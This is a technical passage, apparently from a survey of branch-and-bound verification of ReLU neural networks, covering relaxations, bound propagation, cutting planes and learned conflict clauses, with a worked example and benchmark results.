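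To prove f > 0, the search with refreshing needs three linear programs for f, one at the root and one at each of its two children. Without refreshing, both children would have to split again on h₂, for a total of seven programs. These counts exclude the work of refreshing, which is easy here because the constraint x ≥ −1 directly bounds the only input. With several inputs, a split usually cuts the region at a slant and may leave the range of every input unchanged. Interval arithmetic can then use the split unit's new range in later layers, but cannot tighten the ranges of other units in the same layer or earlier ones. A linear program can tighten those ranges too, because it includes the split as a constraint.

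Bunel and colleagues measured the effect by shrinking an input region around a network's minimum in steps. At each step they either rebuilt all the triangles or only updated the limits on the input. Rebuilding gave higher lower bounds, and the difference was larger on a deep aircraft network than on a shallow one.

They also ran a search that splits on ReLU units, as Planet does, but recomputes every intermediate bound at every node. On the 300-unit aircraft networks it solved many more properties than Planet, even though it averaged 1.69 seconds per node against Planet's 0.0015. The two programs are written in different languages and use different linear-programming software, so the ratio of these times is only a rough guide to how much recomputing the bounds slows each node.

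### How much tight bounds are worth

In *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, Fischetti and Jo (2017) measured how much tight bounds help a commercial integer-programming solver. They trained five small networks to recognise handwritten digits and gave the solver 100 problems for each network, with a limit of 300 seconds each. Each problem was to find the smallest total change to an image's pixels that would make the network choose a particular wrong digit, with a score at least 20% above any other. The solver tried each problem twice, once with the bounds it derives itself and once with bounds that Fischetti and Jo had tightened beforehand.

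| Hidden units | Solved, solver's own bounds | Solved, tightened bounds | Average nodes, own | Average nodes, tightened | Average seconds, own | Average seconds, tightened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 100% | 100% | 1,903 | 552 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 48 | 97% | 100% | 77,878 | 11,851 | 48.2 | 7.5 |
| 46 | 64% | 100% | 228,632 | 20,309 | 158.5 | 12.1 |
| 54 | 24% | 98% | 282,694 | 68,563 | 263.0 | 43.9 |
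| 70 | 7% | 67% | 193,725 | 76,714 | 290.9 | 171.1 |

On the largest network, the share of problems solved to proven optimality rose from 7% to 67%, and the average final gap fell from 71.8% to 11.4%. The average times and node counts understate the improvement, because an unfinished run counts as 300 seconds and includes only the nodes it had reached by then.

The times in the table also exclude the time spent tightening the bounds. For each unit, Fischetti and Jo solved two integer programs, not linear ones, over the layers before it, with a limit of five minutes per bound. If time ran out, they used the best bound the solver had proved. This is practical for 70 units, especially since it happens only once. The bounds cover every possible image, so they could be saved and reused for each new problem. A search that recomputes bounds at every node cannot reuse them this way, because each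 node has its own bounds.

Refreshing took too long on the larger digit networks of Bunel and colleagues. The smaller of their two convolutional networks has 1,226 ReLU units, so a full refresh can require solving up to 2,452 linear programs. The program for the whole network takes 0.17 seconds. If the others took as long, a single refresh would take about seven minutes. Programs for early layers are smaller, so the actual time is shorter, but the search with full refreshing solved none of the easy properties in a preliminary test with a 100-second limit. The search also split on the first undecided unit it found, which is a poor rule, so refreshing may not be the only reason it failed.

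The method that did best on these networks solves only one linear program per node, for f. After a split, it updates the intermediate bounds with interval arithmetic or a formula that needs no solver, whichever gives tighter bounds. It can also keep the same linear program in memory and edit only the constraints that change. For methods that refresh all the intermediate bounds, Bunel and colleagues found it faster to rebuild the program layer by layer at each node.

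A solver can also use linear programs to refresh the bounds of only some layers. One test set consists of small random networks made of two identical halves, whose outputs cancel and leave a constant. Units in the same layer are strongly correlated, so a split on one of them gives a lot of information about the others. On these networks, using linear programs to refresh the bounds of a single layer worked better than using them for every layer or for none.

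### The convex relaxation barrier

Suppose that computing intermediate bounds cost nothing. The relaxed program would still be loose, because it treats each unit separately.

At the root of the worked network, the intermediate bounds are exact, since each unit's input is x plus a constant. The linear program's lower bound is still well below the true minimum because no constraint links h₂ to h₁.

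Many fast verifiers never call a linear-programming solver. Some pass linear bounds from layer to layer, and others work with a dual problem, which replaces each constraint with a penalty for violating it. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved that such a method cannot give a tighter bound than the triangle program if it relaxes each unit separately. Even the dual of the exact problem, in which the ReLUs are not relaxed, has the same optimal value as the triangle program. They call this common limit the convex relaxation barrier.

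To find out whether the fast methods were far below the barrier, which would leave room for a much better algorithm, Salman and colleagues solved the triangle program exactly. They solved two linear programs for every hidden unit on a cluster of 1,000 machines, and the experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. The table gives some of their results for networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. The robust error is the share of test images that the network gets wrong or could get wrong after a permitted change. A verifier has to count any image it can't prove safe as a possible error, so a weaker verifier gives a higher upper limit on the robust error.

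| How the network was trained | Permitted change per pixel | Robust error, from integer programming | Upper limit, exact triangle program | Upper limit, fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.03 | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To do well under the fast method | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

In the first two rows, integer programming gives a range because it did not finish within an hour on every image. For the network trained on adversarial examples, solving the triangle program exactly improved on the fast method by about 10 percentage points, but still failed on a further 27% of images that integer programming had proved safe. In the last row, little is left to gain because the training had favoured networks on which the relaxation is accurate.

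Salman and colleagues name three sources of the relaxation's error. Each triangle depends only on its own unit's range, so the relaxation loses correlations within a layer. Bounds for later layers build on bounds for earlier ones, so errors accumulate. Every unstable unit also adds some error of its own. Better intermediate bounds reduce all three but cannot remove them. Salman and colleagues point out that in deeper networks, the triangle program allows points outside the smallest convex region that contains the network's real behaviour, even with the tightest possible bounds.

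A linear function has the same minimum over the smallest convex region containing the network's real behaviour as over the behaviour itself, so a single linear program over that region would give the exact answer. But *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) notes that constructing this region for a whole network is no easier than the original verification problem.

The barrier limits what one relaxed program can prove, but branch and bound gets past it by solving more programs, since each split removes a triangle. A tighter relaxation is therefore useful to a search only if exploring fewer nodes saves more time than the extra work at each node adds.

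### Tighter constraints for a single unit

The triangle is the smallest convex region for h as a function of z. But z is a sum of several inputs, and very different inputs can give the same z. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, give the example of a unit with z = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, where x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, z is −0.5, and the triangle allows h up to 0.25. The unit's true output satisfies h ≤ 0.5x₂ for every input in this range, and adding this constraint forces h to be 0 at that point.

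The triangle's error can grow without limit as the number of inputs increases. Suppose z is the sum of n inputs, each between −1 and 1. When half the inputs are 1 and the other half are −1, z is 0 and the correct value of h is 0. The triangle allows h to be as large as n/2, whereas the smallest convex region for h as a function of all n inputs allows only h = 0.

Anderson and colleagues found all the inequalities that define this smaller region. There is one for every subset I of the unit's inputs. If the weights wᵢ are positive and input xᵢ lies between Lᵢ and Uᵢ, it is

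h ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − δ)) + (b + Σ wᵢUᵢ)δ,

where the first sum covers the inputs in I and the second covers the rest. For a negative weight, Lᵢ and Uᵢ change places. The standard encoding uses only two of these inequalities: with every input in I, the formula becomes h ≤ z − l(1 − δ), and with none it becomes h ≤ uδ. In the example, putting only x₂ in I gives h ≤ x₂ − 0.5δ. Adding this to h ≤ 0.5δ gives 2h ≤ x₂, which is the missing constraint.

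A unit with n inputs has 2ⁿ of these inequalities, and none is redundant, so a program cannot list them all. Instead, the solver can start with the standard encoding, add the violated inequalities it finds, and solve again. Given a relaxed solution, each input contributes one of two amounts to the right-hand side, depending on whether it is in I. Choosing the smaller amount for each input produces the inequality that the solution violates most, in time proportional to n.

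Anderson and colleagues tested this on a digit network with 692 ReLU units, using 100 problems with a limit of 30 minutes each. The standard encoding left 79 problems unsolved at the limit, and its geometric mean time was 1,233 seconds, compared with 174 with the extra inequalities. On a second network, trained to have smaller weights, the mean fell from 435 seconds to 9. Ranges alone settled 73% of that network's units, compared with 28% in the first.

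They also tried an encoding that is equally tight for each unit and needs only a few constraints, but gives every unit its own copy of all its inputs, so the number of variables grows with the square of the layer width. A tight relaxation does not speed up the search if each linear program becomes too large. This encoding took 890 seconds on the first network and 1,120 on the second, where it was slower than the standard encoding.

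The inequalities remain valid at every node of the tree, but they are guaranteed to be tight only for each unit separately. Anderson and colleagues warn that this guarantee does not extend to the whole network. The inequalities would change nothing in the worked network, because every unit has a single input and its triangle is already as small as possible.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* also tightens the relaxation of single units, and uses the tighter relaxation in two verification algorithms. The faster algorithm passes bounds from layer to layer and verified more cases than even the best possible method based on the triangle relaxation.

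### Constraints on several units at once

The error in the worked network can be removed only by a constraint that involves more than one unit. One such constraint is

h₂ ≤ h₁ − (x + 1)/5.

This inequality holds for every x between −4 and 4, but it is violated by the relaxed solution at the root, where h₂ is 1.5 and the right-hand side is 0. Adding the inequality to the root's program raises the lower bound from −2.5 to 0.4, which proves f > 0 without any split.

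Splitting on h₁ with refreshing also gives 0.4 as the lower of the two children's bounds, because the constraint comes from that split. If h₁ is active, it equals x + 1, and the refreshed line h₂ ≤ 4(x + 1)/5 is the same constraint in another form. If h₁ is inactive, both units output 0 and x + 1 is not positive, so the constraint still holds. Since the constraint holds in both children, it also holds at the parent, which can use it without creating the children.

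Bunel and colleagues observe that the triangle relaxation is the lowest level of the Sherali–Adams hierarchy, a sequence of relaxations whose higher levels constrain groups of units together. They left the higher levels to future work. These levels are difficult to use because there are so many possible groups of units.

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, keep the cost down by constraining only two or three units in each round. They choose them with a score adapted from a rule for choosing splits, on the reasoning that a unit worth splitting on is one whose relaxation is poor. All the chosen units come from the same layer. The method then does the following:

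1. It writes down inequalities that combine the chosen units with coefficients of −1, 0 or 1. There are four combinations for two units and 20 for three.
2. For each inequality, it computes the tightest constant it can prove. It repeats this for every combination of the units' states and keeps the weakest result, which is valid whatever their states are.
3. It adds the inequalities to the relaxation and uses linear programs to tighten the intermediate bounds throughout the network.

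The process runs for up to ten rounds. Shmuel and Katz stop at three units because four would give 72 combinations.

They added the method to the Marabou verifier and tested it on 344 robustness questions about networks that classify digits, with a limit of just under four hours each. Marabou solved 202 with its usual bounds, which it computes by passing linear bounds from layer to layer, and 301 with the new method. A version that applied the same technique to groups of units across the whole network solved only 94, because computing the constraints took so long.

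Even the partial method takes too much computation to repeat during the search. Shmuel and Katz use it once, before the first split, and return to the usual bounds at every later node. On many easy questions, their version was slower than the original Marabou, which could finish before the extra work saved any time.

It is uncertain how well these results carry over to ordinary ReLU networks, because the experiments did not include any. The closest were networks of leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. For one of these, with eight layers of 100 units, the number of questions solved rose from 33 to 98 out of 100. The main comparison also does not show how much of the gain comes from the joint constraints. Unlike the usual method, the new one solves linear programs to tighten the intermediate bounds, and that step alone may account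 for some of the gain.

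## Cheaper bounds and constraints learned from closed branches

The leading verifiers rarely call a linear-programming solver during the search, because on large networks the solver takes too long. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) report in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* that the commercial solver CPLEX could not solve even the root's relaxed program within 200 seconds for image classifiers with between 5.4 million and more than 30 million parameters. Linear-programming algorithms also run as a long series of dependent steps, so they gain little from a graphics processor (GPU), which does many simple calculations at once.

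Fast verifiers instead use a few matrix multiplications to compute bounds for hundreds of nodes at a time. The search may then visit many more nodes, but each takes far less time. Several recent methods reduce the number of nodes by reusing constraints learned from branches the search has already closed.

### Backward bound propagation

The best-known method of this kind is CROWN, which dates from 2018. It begins with f as a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs and works back to the input:

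1. Replace each unit's output h with a linear function of its input z. For an active unit this is z, and for an inactive unit it is 0. For an undecided unit, use a line below the ReLU's graph if h has a positive coefficient, and a line above the graph if the coefficient is negative.
2. Substitute z = w·h′ + b, where h′ is the previous layer's output, and collect the terms.
3. Repeat for each earlier layer, until only the inputs remain.
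4. Set each input to its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and to its upper limit if it is negative.

No replacement can raise the expression's value, so the result is a valid lower bound. The line above the graph is the sloping edge of the triangle relaxation. The line below is αz, for any slope α from 0 to 1. The intermediate bounds l and u come from the same procedure, applied to a hidden unit's input instead of the network's output.

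At the root of the worked network, f = 1 − x + 3h₁ − 3h₂ + 3h₃. The coefficient of h₂ is negative, so (x + 4)/2 replaces it. With a slope of 0 for h₃ and α for h₁, the bound is

f ≥ 1 − x + 3α(x + 1) − (3/2)(x + 4) = (3α − 5) + (3α − 2.5)x.

| Slope α for h₁ | Linear lower bound | Lowest at | Bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 − 2.5x | x = 4 | −15 |
| 1 | −2 + 0.5x | x = −4 | −4 |
| 5/6 | −2.5 | every x | −2.5 |

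All three bounds are valid. The first is no better than interval arithmetic, and the last equals the optimum of the linear program.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, use gradient steps to find good slopes. In the example, as α increases from 0, the bound rises at a rate of 15 until α reaches 5/6, then falls at a rate of 9. The steps may stop short of the best slope or overshoot it, which loosens the bound but leaves it correct. (The paper's formula minimises the lower bound over the slopes, which must be a misprint, since the aim is to maximise it.) Xu and colleagues take 100 steps at the root and at most 10 at each later node, and process 200 to 400 nodes together.

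If the intermediate bounds stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program. But the intermediate bounds depend on the slopes in earlier layers, so the gradient steps can tighten them at the same time. A linear program cannot do this, because treating l and u as variables would make the problem nonlinear. In an example that Xu and colleagues plot, the tuned bound soon becomes tighter than the one from the linear program built with the original intermediate bounds. The tuned bound does not break the convex relaxation barrier, since the barrier already assumes the best intermediate bounds that the triangles allow.

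Xu and colleagues compared their verifier with a method by Bunel and colleagues that solves one linear program per node. Both used the same basic rule for choosing splits. The networks classify small colour images and have 3,172 to 6,244 ReLU units. Each property had a one-hour time limit.

| Test set | Branches, linear programs | Branches, propagation | Seconds, linear programs | Seconds, propagation | Unfinished, linear programs | Unfinished, propagation |
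|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base network, easy | 585 | 2,589 | 522.5 | 11.9 | 0% | 0% |
| Base network, hard | 1,843 | 96,755 | 2,875.2 | 633.9 | 35.2% | 13.0% |
| Wide network | 455 | 53,481 | 3,325.7 | 375.2 | 50.3% | 8.5% |
| Deep network | 365 | 1,439 | 2,855.2 | 81.6 | 54.0% | 1.6% |

On the wide network, the search with propagation explored over 100 times as many branches in about a ninth of the time. Each branch took about 0.007 seconds on average, compared with 7.3 seconds for the search with linear programs. (The averages include unfinished runs.)

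The GPU accounts for only part of the speedup. On the easy properties, processing nodes in batches without tuning the slopes took 587 seconds, longer than solving linear programs. Tuning the slopes without batches took 94 seconds, and doing both took 12. Even on a single CPU core with no GPU, the new verifier was much faster than the one based on linear programs.

### A multiplier for each split

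When the search fixes a unit as active, propagation can replace h with z, but it has no obvious way to use the constraint z ≥ 0, which a linear program includes automatically. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adds this constraint to propagation with a Lagrange multiplier β ≥ 0 that sets the constraint's weight.

If the split requires z ≥ 0, β-CROWN subtracts βz from the expression for f, where the multiplier β is nonnegative. If the split requires z ≤ 0, it adds βz. This never raises the expression for inputs that obey the split, so the minimum of the new expression is a valid lower bound for the child, even if propagation takes that minimum over the parent's whole input region. In practice, β only changes the coefficient of z before propagation passes it back to the previous layer.

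Suppose the search splits the example network on h₁ and keeps the old intermediate bounds. The active child has the constraint x + 1 ≥ 0 and h₁ = x + 1, so f ≥ −2 + 0.5x. The inactive child has the constraint x + 1 ≤ 0 and h₁ = 0, so f ≥ −5 − 2.5x.

| Child | β | Expression to minimise | Lowest at | Bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ active | 0 | −2 + 0.5x | x = −4 | −4 |
| h₁ active | 0.5 | −2 + 0.5x − 0.5(x + 1) = −2.5 | every x | −2.5 |
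| h₁ inactive | 0 | −5 − 2.5x | x = 4 | −15 |
| h₁ inactive | 2.5 | −5 − 2.5x + 2.5(x + 1) = −2.5 | every x | −2.5 |

With β = 0, both children get a worse bound than the root's −2.5, because propagation minimises over inputs outside their regions. With the best multipliers, each child's bound is −2.5, the same as the linear program's.

β-CROWN tunes the multipliers together with the slopes, again by a few gradient steps on many nodes at once. Wang and colleagues report that the resulting search is up to three orders of magnitude faster than searches based on linear programs.

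### Conflicting splits

Without multipliers, propagation can make the search incomplete. In the worked network, h₂ cannot be inactive while h₃ is active, because that would require both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 3. Suppose the search reaches the node where h₁ and h₂ are inactive and h₃ is active. Propagation substitutes these states and gets f = 2x − 8, which gives a bound of −16 at x = −4. Solving a linear program would show that the node is empty. With only the propagation bound and no undecided units left, the search can neither close the node nor split it.

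Xu and colleagues prove the point with an even smaller network. Two units receive the same input x, which lies between −1 and 1, and the network's output f is the difference between the two units' outputs. This is always 0, so the property f ≥ 0 holds. But when the search fixes one unit as active and the other as inactive, propagation gives a bound of −1. This happens at two of the four final nodes, where no further splitting can help.

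Their remedy is to solve linear programs occasionally. They prove that the search is complete if a linear program checks every empty node that has no units left to split. Their verifier also calls the solver when propagation stops improving the bounds, or when 12,000 nodes are open. If the solver closes a node, the verifier next runs it on the node's parent, since closing the parent removes all its descendants. The limit on open nodes would not be enough by itself, because the two-unit network produces only two stuck nodes and the search would never reach 12,000.

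Multipliers can also detect conflicts. For the empty node in the worked network, adding βx for the split on h₂ and subtracting β(x − 3) for the split on h₃ contributes 3β. The bound becomes 3β − 16, which exceeds any threshold once β is large enough. A few gradient steps may not make β that large, so β-CROWN can leave an empty node open for a while, but Wang and colleagues report that it removes many such nodes.

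### Shrinking the input region

Verifiers built on propagation usually compute intermediate bounds once, at the root, and keep them throughout the search. Recomputing them takes a separate propagation for every undecided hidden unit. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network with three hidden layers and 800 to 1,600 undecided units, where recomputing the bounds can take 10 seconds per node. Its method updates them in 0.3 seconds.

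It relies on the linear functions that propagation has already produced. For each hidden unit, the verifier has one function of the inputs that is always below z and another that is always above it. If a split requires z ≥ 0, the upper function must be at least zero, which is a linear constraint on the inputs. The method can use this constraint in two ways:

- Relaxed clipping shrinks the range of each input as far as the constraint allows, using a simple formula. It then takes the minimum and maximum of the stored functions over the smaller ranges, which gives new intermediate bounds for every unit at once.
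- Complete clipping tightens one hidden unit's bound at a time, by minimising or maximising its stored function subject to the constraint. With a multiplier for the constraint, the bound becomes a function of one variable whose graph consists of straight pieces, and sorting the points where they meet is enough to find the optimum. If there are several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time.

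Zhou, Chavez and colleagues also tried replacing complete clipping with a commercial linear-programming solver, limited to ten simplex steps per problem. Each round took 2.47 seconds with the solver, compared with 0.0028 seconds with complete clipping, and accuracy was similar.

The output can also supply a constraint. To prove f > 0, the search can ignore any input where a linear lower bound on f is positive. At the root of the worked network, slopes of 0 give f ≥ −5 − 2.5x, which is positive for x < −2, so only inputs from −2 to 4 remain. The line for h₂ is now 2(x + 2)/3, and slopes of 0 give f ≥ −3 − 3x, which is positive for x < −1. On the remaining range, from −1 to 4, h₁ is always active and the line for h₂ is 4(x + 1)/5. Propagation with the best slope for h₃ then gives a lower bound of 0.4, which proves the property after two rounds of clipping and no splits.

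The lines that gave the poor bound of −15 are the useful ones here. The best slope at the root gives a constant, −2.5, which is never positive and so removes no inputs.

The table gives results for three test sets on which the verifier splits input ranges. They contain, in order, neural controllers, the aircraft networks of Katz and colleagues, and networks used inside computer systems. The times are totals, and the middle column also includes the effect of clipping each child after the split instead of clipping its parent.

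| Test set | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers | 142.3 million nodes, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| Aircraft | 7.2 million nodes, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| Computer systems | 4.4 million nodes, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

For the controllers, complete clipping reduced the number of nodes by 96% but the running time by only 27%. For the computer systems, it halved the number of nodes but took 80% longer than the search without clipping, so node counts alone are not enough to judge its value. It did best on the hardest problems. On a stability property of a flying robot's controller, the search without clipping had not finished after three days. The search took 58 hours and 2.6 billion nodes with relaxed clipping, and 22 hours and 1.1 billion nodes with complete clipping.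 On a larger version of this problem, only the search with complete clipping finished within the time limit.

The gains are smaller but consistent when the search splits on ReLU units. On a set of 100-class image classifiers, adding complete clipping to β-CROWN raised the number of proved properties from 119 to 126 and reduced the average time from 8.2 to 6.6 seconds.

### Cuts from closed branches

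An ordinary search forgets a node once it has closed it. Zhou, Brix and colleagues turn the closed node into a constraint for the rest of the tree. Suppose a node fixes the units in a set A as active and those in a set I as inactive, and its lower bound shows that it contains no counterexample. Any counterexample must then differ from the node in at least one of these units. With δ equal to 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one, this condition is

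(sum of δ over A) − (sum of δ over I) ≤ |A| − 1,

where |A| is the number of units in A. For example, if a node with h₁ and h₃ both inactive closes, the constraint is δ₁ + δ₃ ≥ 1.

In integer programming, a constraint like this, which tightens the relaxation without removing any solution that matters, is called a cutting plane, or cut. An earlier method, GCP-CROWN, made cuts usable in bound propagation by giving each one its own multiplier. It takes its cuts from an integer-programming solver, which works well on small networks, but on the largest ones the solver may find none before time runs out.

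The new method, BICCOS, takes cuts from the search itself. This required changing GCP-CROWN, which could give wrong results if a cut contained a unit that the search had already fixed. In the modified version, all nodes can share the same cuts, whichever units they have fixed.

A cut taken directly from a closed node is useless in the rest of the same tree. Every other open node differs from the closed node in at least one split, so it already satisfies the cut. A useful cut has to involve fewer units, so BICCOS drops some of the splits that contributed least to the node's bound and recomputes the bound. If the node still closes, the remaining splits give a stronger cut.

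One search for f > 0 in the worked network splits on h₁ and then splits both children on h₂ without refreshing the intermediate bounds. The node with h₁ active and h₂ inactive closes with a bound of 2, which gives the cut δ₁ ≤ δ₂. This cut has no effect in the other half of the tree, where δ₁ = 0. But h₂ being inactive is enough on its own for a bound of 2, so BICCOS could drop h₁ and get the stronger cut δ₂ = 1. In the other half, this cut requires h₂ to be active while h₁ is inactive, which is impossible, so that half closes without another split. In a tree this small, checking that h₁ can be dropped takes as much work as it saves.

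Nodes near the root have fewer fixed units, so they give shorter cuts. BICCOS therefore explores the tree level by level. Before the main search, it grows several small trees that split on different units, because a cut from one tree can be useful in another even if it has not been shortened.

The table compares BICCOS with β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN. Each entry gives the average number of nodes, the share of test images proved robust and the average time. The first three networks classify images into ten categories. The BICCOS column shows the default version, which also uses cuts from the integer-programming solver when the network is small enough.

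| Network | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv | 63,810 nodes, 45.5%, 5.2 s | 28,559, 48.5%, 4.8 s | 9,903, 49.0%, 4.3 s |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 1,566 nodes, 51.0%, 0.8 s | 18,271, 54.5%, 3.8 s | 10,060, 56.0%, 5.2 s |
| CNN-B-Adv | 18,106 nodes, 47.5%, 6.4 s | 17,310, 49.0%, 10.1 s | 12,783, 54.5%, 17.8 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,886 nodes, 59.5%, 15.5 s | 1,884, 59.5%, 19.3 s | 1,216, 62.5%, 13.6 s |
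| TinyImageNet | 907 nodes, 67.5%, 28.9 s | 809, 67.0%, 31.6 s | 874, 70.0%, 16.3 s |

BICCOS proved the most images in every row, but its effect on tree size varied. It cut the number of nodes by 84% on CNN-A-Adv, while on CNN-A-Mix-4 the number rose more than sixfold. Some of that rise may come from harder images that β-CROWN could not prove, since these add large trees to the average. On the two largest sets, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, GCP-CROWN obtained no cuts from its solver, while BICCOS found about 150 to 180 per problem.

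Finding the cuts also takes time. Zhou, Brix and colleagues put the time at 2 to 10 seconds for the small trees and 3 to 20 seconds for shortening cuts on hard problems. The time spent on the small trees can slow down problems that would otherwise finish almost at once.

### Conflict clauses

The information in a cut can also be expressed as a conflict clause, a purely logical statement such as "h₁ is active or h₃ is active", which a SAT solver can combine with other clauses. If all but one of the alternatives in a clause are false, the last must be true, so the solver can fix that unit without a split.

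Reluplex and Planet already learned clauses of this kind. NeuralSAT, which Hai Duong and colleagues introduced in 2023, organises the whole search around them. A SAT solver assigns states to the units, and a bounding procedure checks whether the current partial activation state could still contain a counterexample. If not, the solver analyses the conflict, adds a clause and may undo several decisions at once.

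A clause has no effect until the search has fixed all but one of its units. Zhou, Brix and colleagues point out that a cut can act sooner because it constrains the relaxation directly. For example, a relaxed solution with δ₁ = δ₃ = 0.3 violates δ₁ + δ₃ ≥ 1, so adding the cut may raise the bound before either unit is fixed. However, a SAT solver can check thousands of clauses in far less time than it takes to compute one bound.

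Shorter clauses are stronger, just as shorter cuts are. PICID, a method the Marabou verifier uses, derives shorter clauses from a proof that the node is infeasible. When a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them is a contradiction. In the worked network, adding x ≥ 3 to 0 ≥ x gives 0 ≥ 3. This sum uses only the splits on h₂ and h₃, so the clause can leave out h₁ even if the node also fixes it.

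These methods learn only when a node closes. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, also learn constraints before the search begins. Their method fixes each undecided unit as active, then as inactive, and runs a quick bound computation each time. If one state is impossible, the unit must be in the other. If one state forces a second unit into a particular state, the method records that implication. In the worked network, if h₃ is active then h₂ must be active, and if h₂ is active then h₁ must be active. Together, these two implications rule out all the empty activation states.

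The method then uses the implications to shorten the cuts and clauses learned during the search. For instance, if a clause forbids h₂ and h₃ from both being active, h₂ is redundant because h₃ being active already implies that h₂ is active. When the implications alone cannot shorten a clause, the method fixes the clause's units one at a time, starting with the most influential, and stops as soon as a quick bound computation finds a contradiction.

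Davis and Wu added the new method to Marabou, which already used PICID, and to the α,β-CROWN verifier, which already used BICCOS. The table covers properties that the verifier proved, and each cell gives the result without the new method, then with it.

| Verifier and test set | Properties proved | Average nodes | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, aircraft | 99 → 124 | 1,724 → 795 | 142.2 → 75.6 |
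| Marabou, digits | 102 → 137 | 16.0 → 13.3 | 12.8 → 37.7 |
| Marabou, text | 242 → 266 | 3,983 → 2,309 | 42.5 → 25.9 |
| α,β-CROWN, CNN-B-Adv | 95 → 97 | 9,096 → 2,652 | 17.9 → 16.1 |
| α,β-CROWN, TinyImageNet | 131 → 135 | 1,684 → 1,763 | 31.0 → 30.0 |

The benefit is much larger in Marabou than in α,β-CROWN, where removing 71% of the nodes on CNN-B-Adv saved only 10% of the time. The longer average time on digits is partly due to the initial tests, which took 19% of the running time, and may also reflect harder properties that only the new version could prove. The method does not help find counterexamples. On the text networks, Marabou found 575 counterexamples with the method and 596 without it, a difference Davis and Wu attribute to a change in the search order.

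### When a learned constraint stays valid

BICCOS labels a node "UNSAT" both when it is infeasible, and so contains no inputs, and when its bound proves that it contains no counterexample, though it may still contain many inputs. The difference matters when reusing a clause for another problem, because a clause from an infeasible node depends only on the network and the input region, while a clause from a node closed on its bound also depends on the property.

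*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition that covers both kinds. A clause from one problem remains valid for another on the same network if every input allowed in the new problem was also allowed in the old one, and every output that counts as a violation in the new problem also counted as one in the old. This holds because any counterexample that the clause wrongly excluded from the new problem would also have been a counterexample in the old one.

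One application is finding how far an image can change before a network misclassifies it. The verifier tests a series of distances by bisection, and each test can reuse clauses from earlier tests of larger distances. Clauses from smaller distances may not hold, because the new region contains inputs that the earlier search did not cover. Bisection moves to larger distances after a successful proof, so the reusable clauses come only from tests that found a counterexample or ran out of time.

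On 1,000 digit images, reusing clauses in Marabou increased the number of completed tasks from 160 to 185 and reduced the average time from 316 to 234 seconds, a speed-up of 1.35 times. A second experiment tested properties of a spacecraft controller. The verifier divided the input region whenever it ran out of time, and each part inherited the clauses learned on the whole region. The average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds, a speed-up of 1.92 times. Inherited clauses closed a node or fixed a unit only 1.7 times per task on average, so each use probably saved a lot of work.

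Davis and Wu suggest carrying their implications over in the same way, and describe them as facts about a network and an input region, not about a particular problem. That is true only if the bound computation does not use the property. Their definitions refer to the whole problem, including the violation the verifier is looking for, so an implication that depends on the violation may fail when the property changes.

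Minimisation needs more care, because the search closes nodes by comparing them with the incumbent. In the worked network, the node where h₂ is inactive has a lower bound of 2, and the incumbent, x = 3, has a value of 1, so the search closes the node. The resulting clause, "h₂ is active", excludes inputs that are possible but worse than the incumbent. It stays valid for the rest of that search, because the incumbent's value can only fall.

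Now suppose the next task is to minimise f over the smaller region from −4 to 0. Keeping the clause is unsafe even though the region has only shrunk, because the clause came from a search for outputs below 1. The incumbent at x = 3 is now outside the region, so the new search must also cover higher outputs. With the clause in place, the only remaining input is x = 0, where f is 4, and the search would report 4 as the minimum. The true minimum is 2, at x = −1. The condition of Elsaleh and colleagues correctly rules out this reuse.

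A safe way to keep such clauses is to store each one with the lower bound of the node it came from, or +∞ if the node was empty. A clause derived from several others takes the smallest of their bounds, and a shortened clause takes the bound from the check that justified it. A later search over the same region or a smaller one can use a clause whenever its stored bound is high enough to close a node. In the example, the stored bound is 2, so the clause becomes usable once the new search finds an input with an output of 2 or less.

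## Incumbents and the order of search

A node closes when its lower bound reaches the incumbent's value. Tighter relaxations and learned constraints help by raising the lower bound. The search can also close nodes by finding a real input with a lower value, which becomes the new incumbent. How much this helps depends on the order in which the search visits nodes and on whether the task is to find the minimum or only its sign.

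### Why candidates are easy to find

In many integer programs it is hard to find even one solution that satisfies all the constraints. Fischetti and Jo point out that neural networks are an exception. Once the input is fixed, the network itself computes every hidden value and every on/off variable, so any allowed input extends to a feasible solution, and in only one way. (The one exception is a unit whose input is exactly zero, which can count as either on or off.)

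Starting from the on/off variables works much less well, because many activation states are empty. A state chosen at random is empty half the time in the worked network and almost always in larger ones.

This advantage shrinks when the problem also restricts the output. In a search for the smallest change that makes a network misclassify an image, a candidate must be an image that the network gets wrong, and there may be none within the allowed distance. Fischetti and Jo's digit problems are of this kind.

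### Where candidates come from

The search gets one candidate at every node for almost nothing, by running the network on the x in the relaxed solution.

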